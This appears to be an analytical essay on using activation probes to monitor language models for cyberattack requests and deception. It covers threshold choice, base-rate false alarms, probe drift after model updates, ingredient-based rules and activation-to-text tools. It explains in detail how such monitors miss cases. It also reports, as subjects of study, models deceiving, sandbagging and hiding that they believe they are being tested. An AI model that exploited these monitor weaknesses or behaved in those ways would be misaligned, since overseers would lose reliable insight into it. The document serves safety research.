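The first two monitors use the same kind of linear direction and differ mainly in pooling, so the 99% miss rate is not evidence that the direction represents the wrong thing.

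The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and a monitor that keeps interrupting ordinary users is unusable. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity counted for much less.

The probe alone classifies cases with very low or very high scores, and cases that score between the two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a follow-up check. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

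### When a bundle is good enough

A monitor only has to predict whether the concept is present. A probe for cyberattack requests might just add up three ingredients: a mention of malware, a named target and a demand for working code. As long as attack requests have these ingredients and other requests don't, the probe will catch them, and it makes no practical difference whether Gemini has a separate feature for cyberattacks. A developer who insisted on finding that feature first might never build a monitor.

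A monitor that reads a concept's correlated ingredients can fail when those ingredients no longer occur together with the concept. This can happen in deployment, for instance when a probe trained on instructed lies monitors a model that nobody told to lie. It can also happen after further training. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change whether a model refuses while barely changing its harmfulness signal, so a harm monitor that actually reads refusal could stop working after an update. New kinds of cases can also separate the ingredients from the concept, as the failures of deception probes on sandbagging suggest. A monitor that read the concept's own feature would be safer in all three situations, but only if its direction didn't also include the ingredients.

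Even before anything separates them, a single ingredient can make a poor monitor for a rare concept. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is positive, and that the monitor perfectly detects an ingredient that is present in 90% of positive cases and absent from 90% of negative ones. In 100,000 cases there are 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. The monitor catches 90 of the positives, but it also raises 9,990 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are true is

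$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

A higher threshold wouldn't help, because the ingredient really is present in those 9,990 cases.

The next table also covers two ways the correlation could break. In the first, agreement falls to 50% in both groups. In the second, the ingredient stays as common as before but is no longer correlated with the concept.

| | 90% agreement | 50% agreement | Equally common, unrelated |
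|---|---|---|---|
| Positives caught, out of 100 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 49,950 | 10,070 |
| True alarms as a share of all alarms | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AUROC on current cases | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC on the original test set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In both cases the monitor does no better than chance, since 0.1% is also the share of positives among all cases. An operator can't detect this from the score on the original test set, because those texts still contain the old correlation. With 50% agreement, the operator would at least notice five times as many alarms, but if the ingredient stays as common as before, the number of alarms doesn't change either.

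Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Google's ten-token attention probe catches 91% of short attacks and raises false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in nine would be correct.

A follow-up check can improve this considerably if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second detector in the example also has 90% accuracy in each group, makes errors independently of the first, and reviews every alarm. It leaves 81 true alarms and 999 false ones, raising the share of true alarms to 7.5%. A second detector that reads the same ingredient would confirm all 10,080 alarms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, which is a good reason to pair a probe with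 a classifier.

But a cascade like Google's, which sends only uncertain cases to a second check, may miss the errors typical of a monitor that detects a bundle of correlated ingredients rather than the concept itself. A harmless request with all the usual ingredients of an attack can score so high that it never reaches the second check.

### Six checks

The evidence on probes suggests the following checks before anyone relies on such a monitor.

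| Check | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name plausible correlates | Time from people who know the subject and how the data came about | Correlates that nobody thought of |
| Test on cases where concept and correlate disagree | Writing and labelling unusual cases | Other correlates, and probes that read the correlate with its sign reversed |
| Hold out whole kinds of case | Labelled data for several kinds, some of it unavailable for training | Kinds nobody collected, and ingredients common to all the kinds |
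| Vary style in training | Rewriting texts and checking that the labels still apply | Anything that stays the same in every style, such as an instruction to lie |
| Recheck after each model update | A stored test set and a new run each time | New behaviour that the stored texts don't include |
| Report what nobody tested | Little work, but the monitor will look less impressive | All remaining errors, since reporting finds none |

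The list of correlates should include the concept's ingredients and any patterns introduced by whoever built the dataset, such as prompt wording, answer length and format. The list will never be complete. For example, Tagliabue and colleagues chose five kinds of control for pain but did not include sadness.

Cases where a concept and its usual correlates disagree can expose failures that ordinary tests hide. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests detectors that judge whether a model's output breaks a written rule, for example on data protection or healthcare. Replacing the rule with a permissive one should change some verdicts, but deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule left accuracy unchanged for every detector tested, including the activation probes. The scenario alone was evidently enough to predict the labels. One detector correctly located the relevant clause 91% to 95%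 of the time, but hardly changed its verdict when that clause became permissive. Testing whether a verdict depends on a clause therefore requires changing the clause, not just asking the detector to identify it.

Kramár and colleagues also built such cases, which they call hard negatives: harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their ten-token attention probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text itself, raised false alarms on 14% and 0.3%. The topic of cybersecurity may well be an ingredient in these verdicts, but some hard negatives are also closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so the topic need not explain all of the difference. The probes did worse on hard negatives even though their training data included similar examples.

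The team found the 99% miss rate on long prompts because it had held all of them out of training. Testing only on held-out short prompts would have shown a 14% miss rate. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its misses on them from 88% to 1%, but took 22 times as much compute. Better pooling worked nearly as well without the extra compute. Deception has no equally simple fix, because kinds of deception differ in more than length.

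Varying the style of the training data can make a deception probe work on slang, but the probe may still be detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception itself, as in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

### Rechecking after an update

Updating a model can make a probe unreliable even if the same ingredients still accompany the concept, because the update can move the concept directions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then changed the models and left the probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

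The results also depended on the type of monitor. Probes for private information had a drop of this size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently.

Duan then repaired the old probes without any labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and learning to convert one set of activations into the other. This worked in all 111 cases that needed it, although success only meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising it back above 0.70.

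AUROC doesn't measure whether the threshold still works. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through ordinary updates of public models. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases, but in the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. A fall usually means that the monitor has become more permissive and will miss more harmful prompts.

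This problem is easy to detect and fix. A developer can score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and move the threshold until the monitor flags 1% of them again. In the nine cases from Shire and Kim's first round of tests, moving the threshold returned the false-alarm rate to its target. Converting the activations was not enough, because one version of that repair preserved AUROC but left the false-alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test.

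Neither recheck would detect a change in the features that occur alongside the concept. If an update led a model to deceive in a new way, the stored texts would contain no examples of it, so a probe could pass both rechecks and still miss the new behaviour.

### One direction or several ingredient probes

If a monitor is going to depend on ingredients, it may be better to detect them separately and combine them with rules that people can read. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system that detects several "cognitive elements" in a model's activations and applies rules of this kind, such as requiring particular elements to occur together. Because elements appear and disappear as the model writes, each rule covers a stretch of text.

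In the lion example, such a rule could require a hazard, a person nearby and no protection. With accurate ingredient probes, it would not flag a large lion behind glass, which the summed direction does flag. It would also correctly handle the three graded scenes that no weighted sum of the ingredients can. When it raised an alarm, a reviewer could see which ingredient was responsible and check it.

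But the probes' errors add up. If three probes each detect their ingredient 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three succeed in only 86% of dangerous scenes. Someone also has to write the rule, which is easier for lions than for deception, where the ingredients include what the speaker believes and wants. *GAVEL* warns that overly broad elements bring back the false alarms of general misuse categories.

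A single direction is simpler than a rule that combines separate probes. It could also work better if it isolates the concept's own feature, because it might then respond to dangers that no rule mentions, such as a gas leak. If the direction is instead a sum of the same ingredients the rule uses, nobody can see which of them caused an alarm. Separate probes seem better when people can state how the ingredients combine.

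### Turning activations into text

Anthropic is also working on ways to read activations without a concept direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, so reading its output may reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

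*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation vector into a description, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The team corroborated its audit findings with independent methods.

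A description doesn't require anyone to choose the concept beforehand, so it could mention screaming people when a researcher had only listed lions and glass. But training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum critique, objects that the tool can invent thoughts and that no one can trace a given phrase back to the part of the activations that led to it.

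The tool also doesn't show whether a concept has its own feature. Suppose the activations represent only a lion, a person and the absence of glass between them. The first copy is a language model, so it can infer danger from these three ingredients and write "a lion is about to attack someone". The second copy can infer the ingredients from that sentence and rebuild the vector. The reconstruction would be accurate and the description would convey danger, even though the original activations didn't represent danger itself.

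### Can validation replace understanding?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change and defended it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress by experiment, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. A deception probe fits this approach because researchers can train and test it without knowing how the model deceives.

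Critics answer that researchers who skip the work of understanding a model when they build a probe will have to do it when they validate the probe. To test a deception probe, researchers need examples of real deception, and may have to look inside the model to recognise them. If they prompt a model to deceive, the probe may detect traces of the prompt instead of deception. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need to know how honest models score, and ordinary differences in training may shift those scores. The critics accept probes for misuse, because a person can read a request and judge whether it is harmful, but they object to probes for concepts that nobody can label from the text alone.

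Many uses of a probe don't require this much certainty. A developer can use one to pick out the riskiest actions, then block them or have the model try again. Experiments on models trained to misbehave give some idea of how well this works. Nobody can fully confirm that it also works in deployment, but it probably reduces risk somewhat. Deeper methods have the same problem, because current explanations of model behaviour leave out a great deal and need validation themselves.

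This reply is convincing as long as the probe only adds scrutiny. In the example with 90% agreement, about one in 9,000 cases without an alarm is positive, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If agreement has fallen to 50%, a case without an alarm is as likely to be positive as any other. A developer who uses the alarms only to choose actions for review would then waste effort, but one who had dropped other safeguards because the monitor raised no alarms would be relying on a signal that carries no information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. For deception probes in particular, that is a strong reason to keep the other safeguards.
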